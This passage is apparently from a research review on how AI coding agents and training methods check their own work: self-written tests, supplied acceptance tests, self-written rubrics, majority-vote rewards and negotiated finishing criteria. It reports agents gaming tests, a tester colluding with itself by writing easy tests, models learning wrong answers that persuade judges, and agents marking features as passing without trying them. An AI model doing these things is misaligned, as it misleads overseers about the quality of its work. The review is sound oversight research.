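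An overseer could use the same method as a stronger acceptance test. If the overseer supplies a demonstration program that calls the library, code in the agent's own demonstration won't help the agent pass. The overseer would have to specify the names of the library's parts in advance or write a new program for every delivery, as the researchers did.

The experiment covers one job and two agents, with three runs for each combination of model and instructions. Agents with the suite also received a copy of the React version's demonstration pages, and the instructions without the warning left out other guidance too. So it isn't clear whether removing the warning caused the bypassing in two of Claude's runs, or how often agents would do this on other jobs.

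The same weakness can appear in a single test. Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes a bug in Django, a web framework, where the command to flush output (send waiting text out immediately) did nothing. A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, changed the code to flush after every write but left the flush command broken. The patch also made Django crash on outputs that can write but not flush. The project's own test writes some text, gives the flush command, writes again and checks that a flush happened. It passes because the writes themselves trigger a flush. As with the data table, the test checked that something happened but not which code made it happen.

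### What agents leave out of their own tests

Agents seldom skip checking their work, even without a supplied test suite. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks and found that they tried to check a finished answer 99.5% of the time. Many wrong answers passed the check. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agents fixed it only 49% of the time.

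A check may pass whether or not the bug is fixed. Suppose a program writes dates in the wrong format for the user's country, and an agent changes the code and tests that the output is text. That test would have passed before the change too. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, looked for such cases by rerunning agents' checks on the original, faulty code. Across 643 attempts to repair 110 bugs, 46.0% of the passing checks that could be compared gave no evidence of whether the bug was gone. In 23.8% of the attempts made without prompting about evidence, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than such checks.

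Testing whether an agent's check also passes on the faulty code is easy, because it requires only the old code, not the right answer. Xu and Wu told the agent during its work when one of its checks did this. The share of patches submitted on irrelevant evidence fell by 7.8 percentage points more than it did with a general reminder to consider the evidence. The agent did not fix detectably more bugs, but better evidence may still help whoever decides whether to accept the patch.

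*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found agents' test suites more comprehensive overall than human ones, although their quality fell faster on large projects and much of the advantage came from writing more tests. Some of the tests were empty in a stricter sense than Xu and Wu's, because they still passed after the researchers removed the contents of the function under test.

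The most recent evidence is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, series of 20 requests to change the same program. Hidden tests checked each result, but the agents never learned the outcome. They declared a request finished once their own tests passed, and those tests barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. On average, the final program passed every hidden test in 51% of the series. After an undetected mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, partly because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder.

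A language model that investigated the doubtful cases attributed about a sixth of all failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. Even so, *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also had ten agents extend their own earlier code, reports that in 94.9% of the stages after a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Its tests rarely rechecked what it had built before.

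### Whether writing more tests helps the agent

Agents that write more of their own tests might not do better work, judging by the 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified that Chen and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the problems and solved 74.4%, only slightly more than GPT-5.2, which hardly ever wrote test files.

Instructions for or against writing tests made no significant difference to the number of problems solved either. When told to write test files, GPT-5.2 began doing so on 93.2% of the problems. It solved 359 problems both with and without the new instructions, but with them it failed 27 that it had solved before and solved 27 that it had failed. It also produced about 20% more text per problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer problems with similar instructions than without them.

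Two models that usually wrote tests were told not to. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems while reading 49% less text, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer while reading 33% less. The plausible range for the change in Kimi's success rate runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so writing tests may have helped. Both models could still run the project's existing tests and try out code with one-off commands.

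Chen and colleagues studied only working tests, measuring whether writing test files helps an agent produce better work. They did not measure how often bad work passes the agent's tests, which an overseer who accepts work on the basis of those tests needs to know. A test can be useless for finding a fix but good at exposing a bad one, or the reverse.

For each of the five models that wrote enough tests to analyse, more than half of the assertions required an exact value. Such an assertion can't expose the agent's misreading of the problem if the agent took the value from that misreading.

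### Giving a repair agent the acceptance tests

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) compares human-written and model-written tests on the same benchmark. Its system, also called TDFlow, divides a repair among several agents. One reads the code and the failing tests and proposes a patch, but can't edit files or run commands. The system applies the patch and runs the tests. For each test that fails, another agent steps through the program with a debugger and writes a report on the cause. The first agent then uses the reports to propose a new patch to the original code. This cycle runs for up to ten rounds.

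With the human-written tests, the system solved 94.3% of the problems. When it had to write its own tests first, it solved 68.0% (69.8% according to the paper's introduction) at about four times the cost. GPT-5 did the repairs in both cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the system's own tests. The 94.3% figure excludes 45 of the 500 problems, which the system couldn't run. Counting those 45 as failures would lower the figure to about 86%, still far above 68.0%.

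Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now writing good tests rather than writing code that passes them. They call a test successful if it fails on the original code and passes once the developers' fix is in place. Where all the model's new tests met this standard, the system solved 93.3% of the problems, nearly as many as with human tests. This comparison somewhat overstates the quality of the model's tests, because a model probably writes good tests more often for problems that are clear and easy to fix. An overseer also can't select these cases in advance, because checking whether a test passes on the fixed code requires already having the right fix.

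The human-written tests were also the benchmark's own acceptance tests, which agents normally never see. OpenAI's audit found that some of them contain details missing from the task description, such as function names, and an agent that can read the tests learns these details. So part of the 26-point gap comes from knowing how the benchmark would judge the work, and would remain even if the model wrote excellent tests.

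Using the acceptance tests this way also left no held-out tests to show what the patches had left out. Ma and colleagues found the missing libraries because they inspected the code as well as the score. TDFlow counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests, though METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed this benchmark's tests.

TDFlow does guard against cruder gaming. Patches can't alter the test folders, agents can't see files outside the project, and the system repeatedly reminds them to fix the underlying problem. Three engineers then inspected the patches and logs from 800 runs for 13 warning signs, including disabled tests, stored answers and code that works only during testing. They found seven cases of gaming, defined as patches that two of the three engineers flagged, and these were counted as failures.

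That rate is low, but without a comparison to a version that lacked the safeguards, it doesn't show how much cheating they prevented. The list of signs also covers ways to cheat on the tests but not failures to meet requirements that the tests don't check. GPT-5.5's duplicate sorting code would probably have passed this inspection, because it was ordinary working code in the wrong place.

Freezing the tests is another safeguard. TDFlow never changes a test after the repair begins, which stops an agent from weakening a test that it can't pass. But when the model has written the tests, freezing them also preserves any mistakes. If no patch passes every test, TDFlow partly compensates by choosing the one that passes the most new tests without breaking any old ones. It still solved most problems where some of the model's tests were bad, but did much worse where none were good.

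### Combining the agent's tests with an outside check

The three comparisons suggest that agents left to choose their own tests tend to leave requirements unchecked, and that supplied tests narrow the work to what they check. The evidence for the second effect comes mainly from a single job, although the *SpecBench* results are consistent with it. Whether the overseer should always supply the tests, as the scores alone would suggest, depends on how much of what the overseer wants is left out of those tests. A good test for a bug fix may leave out little, but the data-table suite left out the main requirement, that the result be a library.

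An overseer can also give an agent information without giving it the tests. When a request failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at repair. The share of request series that ended with a fully working program rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, later requests were no more likely to fail than if it had never made one. But the repairs sometimes broke other things, and the share of series in which a working feature broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

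Falsely rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered the share of series completed by at most 2 points for the two models the researchers tried. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare rejection for three rounds, but it also tells the agent which tests it has to satisfy.

A second agent was a poor substitute for the hidden tests. Models reviewing a piece of work were right about whether it was correct 53% of the time. They saw the work only after it was done, whereas in some newer arrangements the agent that builds and the agent that evaluates agree on the criteria first.

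## Training a model on tests or rubrics that it writes itself

Training uses up tests much faster than a single job does, because the model learns nothing more from a test once every attempt passes it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code-A1* that even carefully prepared coding problems usually come with only three to five tests, which don't get harder as the model improves.

A model that writes tests can supply as many as training needs, make them harder over time, and look for faults that the original tests miss. In one problem in *Code-A1*, a program must find every group of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without listing any group twice. An early solution passed all the supplied tests, although it could return the same group twice. A trained tester tried the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0, which exposes the fault.

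### How a model can collude with itself

Suppose one model works as both coder and tester. As coder, it earns the share of tests that its program passes. As tester, it earns the average of the share of its tests that are valid and the share that the program fails.

| Tests written | Valid | Passed | Coder's reward | Tester's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
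| Hard | 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A tester trained on its own reward would learn to write hard tests. But if the model is trained on the sum of the tester's and coder's rewards, it learns to write easy tests, because they raise the coder's reward by 0.6 and lower the tester's by only 0.2. This is self-collusion, and it can happen without the model planning it.

A tester that can read the program can pick inputs that the program obviously handles. If the overseer hides the program, the tester can't tailor easy tests to it, but it also can't look for that program's particular bugs, so its tests become generic. Even then, the tester can choose inputs that are easy for almost any program, such as an empty list.

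Wang and colleagues treat self-collusion as an established danger but don't measure it. They cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), which studied models tampering with their own rewards, not a model trained as both coder and tester. In their own self-play runs, where one model fills both roles, they always hide the program to prevent collusion, so the runs don't measure how often it would happen otherwise. The example above also depends on adding the coder's and tester's rewards together. If each reward were used only to train its own role, the model would have no direct incentive to collude, even though both roles share one set of weights.

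### Two models with opposed rewards

Code-A1 trains two separate models, which start as copies of the same small coding model. The coder writes eight programs for each problem. The tester reads each program and writes sets of five tests. Each test consists of an input and the output the tester predicts. The training software then runs every input through a correct solution supplied with the problem. It discards tests that crash or repeat another test. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the software substitutes the right one and keeps the test, but counts it as invalid when calculating the tester's reward.

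When a program fails a test, the test goes into a store that the paper calls the Mistake Book, and it stays there until later programs have passed it often enough. Let V be the share of new tests that are valid, P_new the share of new tests that the program passes, and P_old the share of stored tests that it passes. The rewards are:

- Coder: (P_old + P_new) / 2
- Tester: αV + (1 − α)(P_old − P_new + 1) / 2

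If the store has no tests for a problem, the coder's reward is P_new, and the tester's second term becomes (1 − α)(1 − P_new). With α at 0.5, as in the main experiments, this gives the rewards in the table above.

Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and 80% of the new ones are valid. The coder's reward is 0.5 and the tester's is 0.7. If the tester switched to trivial tests, the coder's reward would rise to 0.8 and the tester's would fall to 0.65. Because the tester is now a separate model and doesn't share the coder's reward, training steers it back toward harder tests.

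With the store, the coder can't earn full marks on the latest tests while reintroducing old bugs. Without the store, the smallest coder's average score fell from 56.95 to 55.78.

The weight α balances validity against difficulty in the tester's reward. With α at 0, the tester had no incentive to predict outputs correctly, and its training became unstable. With α at 1, it earned reward only for validity, so it drifted to trivial tests, which inflated the coder's reward. That run is the paper's best evidence that testers drift toward easy tests, and it involved no collusion, because the two models were separate.

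### What the opposed rewards achieved

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with training on the supplied tests and with self-play. The scores are averages over three coding benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Supplied tests | Self-play, program hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
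| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scores highest at every model size, but its lead over training on the supplied tests is never much more than one point, and at the largest size it is about a third of a point. The table gives one score per configuration, so some of the lead may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues call the supplied tests human-annotated, but the tests come from KodCode, which its creators describe as a synthetic dataset, so models may have written many of them.

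The gain seems to come from reading the program rather than from separating the models. When the researchers hid the program from Code-A1's tester, the smallest coder scored 55.00, slightly worse than with self-play. The tests also did not need to keep changing. A new coder trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished tester scored 56.75, which kept most of the improvement over the supplied tests. A fixed set from the untrained tester gave 55.40, still more than four points above the score before training.

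In all the Code-A1 runs, the overseer's correct solution determines what each output should be, and the tester only chooses which inputs to try. A tester that chooses weak inputs can let a bug through, but it can't get a wrong output marked as right. This suits training, where the overseer can reuse already solved problems. An overseer who wants new software has no such solution, and Wang and colleagues list the need for one as a limitation.

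### Rewarding tests that separate right from wrong

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, train a single model to write both programs and tests. Their method, CURE, needs trusted tests for each problem but no correct solution. As coder, the model earns a point for each trusted test its program passes. The tests it writes don't affect that reward, so writing easy ones doesn't raise it.

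The tester earns reward for sorting programs correctly. A program counts as right if it passes all the trusted tests. A new test that accepts every right program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects any right program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose the coder has written three right programs and five wrong ones:

| New test | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Reward |
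|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Demanding and correct | 3 | 1 | +4 |
| Expects a wrong output | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Impossible to pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trivial and impossible tests both earn nothing. The paper warns that a simpler reward, for accepting all the right programs, would encourage trivial tests.

CURE's tester can't learn to find bugs that the trusted tests miss. The program that returned the same triple twice passed every supplied test, so CURE would count it as right. A new test that exposed the fault would fail a program counted as right, so it could never earn a positive reward. Code-A1 avoids this problem because it uses a correct solution, which gives the right output for any input.

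CURE improved the coding accuracy of its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models by 5.3%, or by 9.0% when the model wrote 16 programs and chose the one that passed the most tests it had written. *Code-A1* reports that its 3-billion-parameter coder beats CURE's 7-billion-parameter one, 66.15 to 64.33, but CURE started from general models and Code-A1 from models specialised in code. Before this training, Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter starting model already scored 68.35, above the 68.05 of CURE's 14-billion-parameter model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which way of rewarding tests is better.

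### One model that writes answers and rubrics

For work that no program can check, the model can write rubrics instead. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write both answers and the rubrics for judging them. A much smaller judge model, which stays unchanged, scores each answer from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B alternates between 50 steps of learning to write answers that score well and 50 steps of learning to write better rubrics.

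To reward a rubric, the method takes two answers to the same question, one recent and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, and has the judge score both:

reward = 0.7 × (later score − earlier score) + 0.3 if the rubric is in the right format

If the later answer scores 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5, the rubric receives 0.51. A rubric so easy that both answers get full marks receives only the 0.3 for format.

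The trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. With the same judge but rubrics from GPT-4.1, the average was 66.7%, and with rubrics from Qwen3-8B before training, it was 67.5%. The lowest average, 59.7%, came from a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single number without stating criteria. Yet on a standard test of distinguishing better answers from worse ones, that reward model was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the trained rubrics. So a judge that ranks a fixed set of answers well isn't necessarily a good source of reward, because training produces new answers that exploit its mistakes.

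About nine tenths of EVOLM's 2.6-point average lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from one coding benchmark, on which the scores were 86.2% and 58.7%. Without that benchmark, the averages are 67.7% and 67.4%. On AlpacaEval, the only benchmark of open-ended writing, EVOLM scored 42.2%, below both GPT-4.1's rubrics (45.5%) and the untrained model's (45.9%). With larger or smaller judges, the overall average ranged from 66.5% to 69.3% with no clear relation to judge size, so chance could explain much of the 2.6-point lead.

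The rubrics also became more concrete. When asked for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria about method, while the trained model put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144. The small judge can check that easily, but the model has written its own solution into the test. If that solution had been wrong, the rubric would have rewarded answers with the same mistake.

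### Whether later answers are better

Li and colleagues treat the later answer as the better one because the model improves during training. But it improves only if the rubrics are good, and the method judges the rubrics by whether they favour later answers. If training happened to make answers longer, a criterion that rewards length would favour later answers and earn reward, and the next 50 steps would make answers longer still. The procedure can't distinguish this drift from improvement. The worry is realistic because rubric training made answers longer and worse in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of rubrics that evolve with the model.

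Training does seem to have improved the rubrics. On HealthBench, rankings based on the trained model's rubrics agreed with rankings based on doctors' rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model's rubrics and about 50% expected from guessing.

The method also worked nearly as well without the assumption. In one variant, the model wrote the better answer while seeing the rubric and the worse one without it. In another, it guessed a question from the better answer, then answered that question to produce the worse one. Both variants averaged 68.6%, compared with 69.3% for the contrast between later and earlier answers alone. The paper describes a mixture of all three methods as its default, but the mixture averaged 67.8%.

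### Tying rubrics to correct answers

Rewards for writing rubrics have a firmer basis when the correct answers are known. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCER, a method in which a model writes criteria, such as avoiding tangents, for its own reasoning on mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and a separate, unchanging model checks which attempts meet each criterion. A criterion counts only if meeting it correlates with reaching the correct answer (above 0.2) and at least one attempt doesn't meet it. The model's reward for writing the rubric is the share of its criteria that count.

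An attempt earns 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a rubric score between 0 and 1 for its reasoning. Even a bad rubric can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, because a correct answer earns at least 1 in total and a wrong answer earns at most 0.

RLCER raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 1.3 points for an eight-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for a four-billion-parameter one, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. It did slightly worse on one benchmark at each size.

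Sheng and colleagues also tried rewarding the rubric writer only for correct formatting. The model then met its own criteria more and more often, but the criteria became no better at predicting correct answers. With the full reward, they became better at this and harder to meet. The format-only result resembles the Code-A1 run with α at 1, where the test writer also had no incentive to write hard tests and the tests became easier for the model.

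In another run, the reward came only from the rubric, and the model still improved, while random rewards led to no improvement. Sheng and colleagues take this as evidence that self-written rubrics are reliable without outcome rewards. But the correct answers still determined which criteria counted, so the run doesn't show that the rubrics would work without those answers.

### Rubrics from the previous round

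Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, have a model search for evidence about each question and write a rubric from what it finds. They train the model on those rubrics, have the trained model write new ones, and repeat. Training rewards the model for satisfying the rubrics, with no separate reward for writing good ones.

After three rounds of training on its own rubrics, an eight-billion-parameter model scored higher than one trained on GPT-5's rubrics on all three multiple-choice benchmarks of expert knowledge, but lower on all three benchmarks of research tasks. As with EVOLM, the model's own rubrics did worst by comparison on open-ended work, where overseers most need rubrics. The original model reached similar scores when trained only on the third round's rubrics, so the improvement came from the rubrics rather than the extra training.

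Such rubrics can contain mistakes. In the first round, a rubric about stroke prevention rewarded answers that recommended overlapping the blood thinner warfarin with newer drugs, which goes against standard practice. The second round's rubric dropped the error, but this is only one case, and the first had already rewarded the bad advice.

Mei and colleagues then deliberately continued for too long with a 30-billion-parameter model.

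| Round | Average on research tasks | Average reward from its own rubrics | Share of extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 51.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Could not be evaluated | 0.19 | 0.77 |

In round 4 the model wrote fluent text that had little to do with the question, and its reward was the highest so far. In round 5 its answers to each question became nearly identical, so GRPO had no differences to learn from and training stalled.

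The last column shows the share of answers that scored either 0 or at least 0.99. Mei and colleagues propose stopping when this share exceeds both 0.15 and twice its value in the previous round. This rule would have ended the run after round 3, before the collapse. As written, it would not have stopped the run of a 14-billion-parameter model, though they say it worked there too. By their figures, that model's share rose only from 0.026 to about 0.06, well below 0.15.

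### Training on the model's own votes

A model can also be trained without tests or rubrics, using agreement among its own answers as the reward. It answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Suppose a model answers the rectangle problem ten times, giving 96 five times, 144 three times and two other numbers once each. Only the answers of 96 earn the reward, so the next update makes 96 more likely, and eventually the model stops answering 144. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

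Even so, the method often works at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on votes did about as well as training on correct answers for two sets of mathematics problems. For a third set, models trained either way improved at a similar rate early on, but only those trained on correct answers kept improving.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, explains the early success with figures from one run. At the start, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. This is because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If two attempts out of ten give the wrong answer 96 and the other eight give eight different wrong answers, the two are wrongly rewarded but the other eight correctly get nothing.

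Training then removes the variety that made the votes useful. In one run covered by the review, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another run, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In large-scale experiments with rewards based on votes or on the model's confidence, every reward tested eventually led to collapse. Even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps.

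*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how this process can end. After 846 training steps on science problems, a three-billion-parameter model calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and it earned full reward both times because giving the same answer to every question guarantees agreement.

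*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training succeeded early and then collapsed, but that training on small datasets prevented the collapse. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which training without correct answers works are unsettled.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

A similar problem arises when the model's own verdict replaces the vote. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that evaluated its own solutions improved strongly at first. When the researchers trained it for much longer, it learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

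*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) isolates the effect of the reward by keeping the data and algorithm the same. Training a model to satisfy its own judgment raised the judge's scores by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. Rewarding it for matching the correct answer instead raised accuracy by 0.03 and hardly changed the judge's scores.

Asking other judges didn't help much. After one round of self-judged training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers where at least one of them had not accepted the model's earlier answer. In 117 of those cases, none of them had. The training had taught the model to write wrong answers that persuade judges in general, so an overseer who adds a second or third judge may get less protection than expected.

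Keeping the judge fixed isn't a reliable defence either. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model exploited a frozen confidence score near training step 100, while a score that changed with the model kept working for 150 steps. In longer runs, scores that changed with the model also failed.

A few correct answers can help a great deal, though apparently no single amount is always enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, supplying them for 10% or even 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. But in a study of voting covered by *Checking the Checkers*, correct answers for 20% of problems prevented collapse only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately rather than at random.

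The outside check can also be a program. When training accepted the majority answer only if it came with a proof that the proof checker Lean could verify, results were about as good as when training used correct answers. Even a poor check can help. When a verifier approved an answer, it was right only 25% to 39% of the time, yet using it to weight votes beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer it rejected, however, made results worse.

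### What the test writer gains and what it cannot change

| Method | What earns the test writer reward | What the model cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Valid tests that the coder fails | A correct solution to each problem |
| CURE | Separating right programs from wrong ones | Trusted tests |
| RLCER | Criteria that go with correct answers | Correct final answers |
| EVOLM | Criteria that favour later answers | A small frozen judge |
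| Repeated rubric rounds | No separate reward | Evidence from searches |
| Majority vote | Agreement among its own answers | Nothing |

The first three methods differ in whether they use one model or two, but all reward the test writer for something other than the solver passing and check the result against something outside the model. EVOLM provides the most direct evidence that the number of models matters less than the rewards. When Li and colleagues used separate models for answers and rubrics, the average was again 69.3%.

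A good reward for the test writer isn't enough. EVOLM doesn't reward its rubric writer for easy rubrics, but no part of the procedure can verify whether an answer is true. Li and colleagues trained the model's answers for 500 steps, and some of the vote-based runs took longer than that to collapse. So EVOLM might be more stable than voting, or it might fail in a longer run.

An outside check on the tests isn't enough if the test writer isn't also rewarded for making them difficult. Code-A1's tester wrote trivial tests when it was rewarded only for their validity, even though each was checked against a correct solution. The check prevented the tests from requiring wrong outputs, but the coder no longer learned much from them.

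The methods with the strongest checks all rely on problems that somebody has already solved. For open-ended work, an overseer may have no correct answer to supply, but they can still read a rubric before it is used to reward the model. A neurologist who read the first-round rubric on stroke prevention could have removed the line about warfarin before any answer earned credit for it.

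## Criteria the agent proposes and the overseer approves before work starts

In a negotiated test, the overseer reads the criteria before any work depends on them. The overseer is often a person, for example when a software supplier drafts a test plan for its customer to approve. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineering report on a system for long coding runs in which a second model approves the criteria.

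### Agreeing on "done" before each stage

The system has three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It leaves out most technical detail because an early technical mistake would spread to everything built on it. The generator then builds the program in stages called sprints, one feature at a time, and the evaluator tests the result.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), an account of a talk by two Anthropic employees, gives the evaluator's usual objections as excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The two agents exchange files until they agree, and the generator writes no code before then. Anthropic calls the agreement a sprint contract.

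When the generator finishes a sprint, the evaluator opens the running program in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It checks the criteria in the contract, then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each grade has a hard threshold, and the sprint fails if it falls below any of them. The generator then gets a detailed account of what went wrong. The thresholds apply whatever the two agents have agreed, so they act much like the floor under the agent's choice in the delegation model.

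In one run, the engineer who built the system asked in one sentence for a program for making retro video games. The planner turned that request into 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator found faults such as a logic error affecting the delete key and a mistake in routing web requests that had got past the unit tests.

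The engineer also gave the same request to a single agent. Its game maker looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the keyboard. The three-agent version produced a playable game, although the player's character sank into platforms and got stuck at a wall too high to jump. The three-agent run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run.

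### An evaluator that talked itself out of faults

The engineer separated building from judging because agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient at first. It found real faults, convinced itself they were minor, and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

To correct this, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts a person would have disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, though the evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work, but a person still had to decide how strict the evaluator should be.

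The wording of criteria also affected the work directly. In an earlier experiment on web design, the engineer gave the same four criteria to the generator and the evaluator. Even before receiving feedback, the generator produced better first drafts than designs made without criteria. But the phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs toward one look. An overseer who approves a list of criteria is therefore approving instructions as well as a test.

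### Dropping the contracts

The first version of the system ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and their agreements, so the evaluator judged the program only after the generator had built all of it. This version made a music-production program in about four hours for $124. In its first review, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in its second, that the record button did not record. The planner had included the missing features in its specification, so criteria written before the work still mattered without the detailed negotiation.

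Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. The same may be true of the contracts, but these few runs can't show whether it is, because none of them tested the agreement step on its own. The single agent had no contract, but it also had no planner, no evaluator and only a small fraction of the budget. For the same money, the engineer could have run it 20 times and kept the best result. The later run dropped the contracts but also used a different model and task. The runs are reasonable evidence that an untuned evaluator is too lenient, but very weak evidence of how much it helps to agree on criteria first.

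### A feature list that the builder may not edit

Anthropic's earlier design, from November 2025, set the whole list of criteria at the start. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes two problems that led to this design. Claude would try to build an entire program at once and run out of working memory halfway through. Later, in a new session, it would see how much already existed and declare the job done.

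In the first session, the agent therefore listed everything the program had to do. For a copy of the claude.ai chat site, the list had over 200 features, all initially marked as failing. One entry required the "New Chat" button to create a fresh conversation and gave five steps for testing it, including checking that the conversation appeared in the sidebar. In later sessions, the agent built one feature at a time, tested it and marked it as passing.

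Anthropic's instructions to Claude included the sentence "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests", according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of the design. Anthropic also stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to tamper with it than with ordinary text. Neither measure could prevent an edit, so TDFlow's block on changes to the test folders was a firmer safeguard.

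The instructions forbade the builder to change the tests, but it still ran them itself and recorded the results. Claude tended to mark features as passing without trying them as a user would, until its developers gave it a browser and told it to test with that. The browser tool still did not show one type of pop-up window, and features that relied on it stayed buggier.

AI Engineer reports that fixing the list so early also forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions, because hundreds of features had been specified in advance. The sprint contracts avoided some of this by leaving the details of each stage until the generator was about to start it.

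### Finishing conditions in coding tools

Commercial coding tools usually use much shorter criteria. The user of Claude Code's /goal command states a finishing condition. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends including a measurable end state, a way to prove it, and any constraints on how the agent reaches it. For example, the condition might require all the tests in one folder to pass with no other test file modified. After each turn, a smaller model classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible, and if it is not yet met, the agent uses the smaller model's reason to guide its next turn.

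The checker reads only the conversation. Osmani (2026) warns in *Practical Loop Engineering* that it assesses only whether the user's stated rules have been met, not whether the work is good. A user who wants a firmer check can attach a script that runs whenever the agent tries to stop.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar command, which left its experimental stage in May 2026 (gihyo.jp, 2026). If the goal is hard to define, Codex can interview the user and draft one with clear success criteria (OpenAI, *Prompting*). This is a negotiated test if the user reads the draft before Codex starts. But Codex itself then decides when it has met the condition (OpenAI, *Follow a goal*). OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop* describes a stricter version for a rival agent, in which a second model searches the record of the run for evidence such as file contents and test results.

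| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | Who decides whether the work meets them | What that judge examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list, November 2025 | The agent's first session | The building agent | The running program |
| Sprint contracts, March 2026 | Generator, with the evaluator's approval | Evaluator | The running program |
| Claude Code's /goal | User | A smaller model | The conversation |
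| Codex's /goal | User, or Codex on request | Codex | Its own checks |
| OpenHands' /goal | User | A second model | The record of the run |
| Anthropic's outcomes feature | User | A separate grader | The finished work |

The last row is the rubric-and-grader service for developers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using it succeeded up to 10 percentage points more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The figure comes from the company's own tests and combines the effects of having a rubric, an outside grader and extra rounds of revision.

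### Finding the gaps before paying for the work

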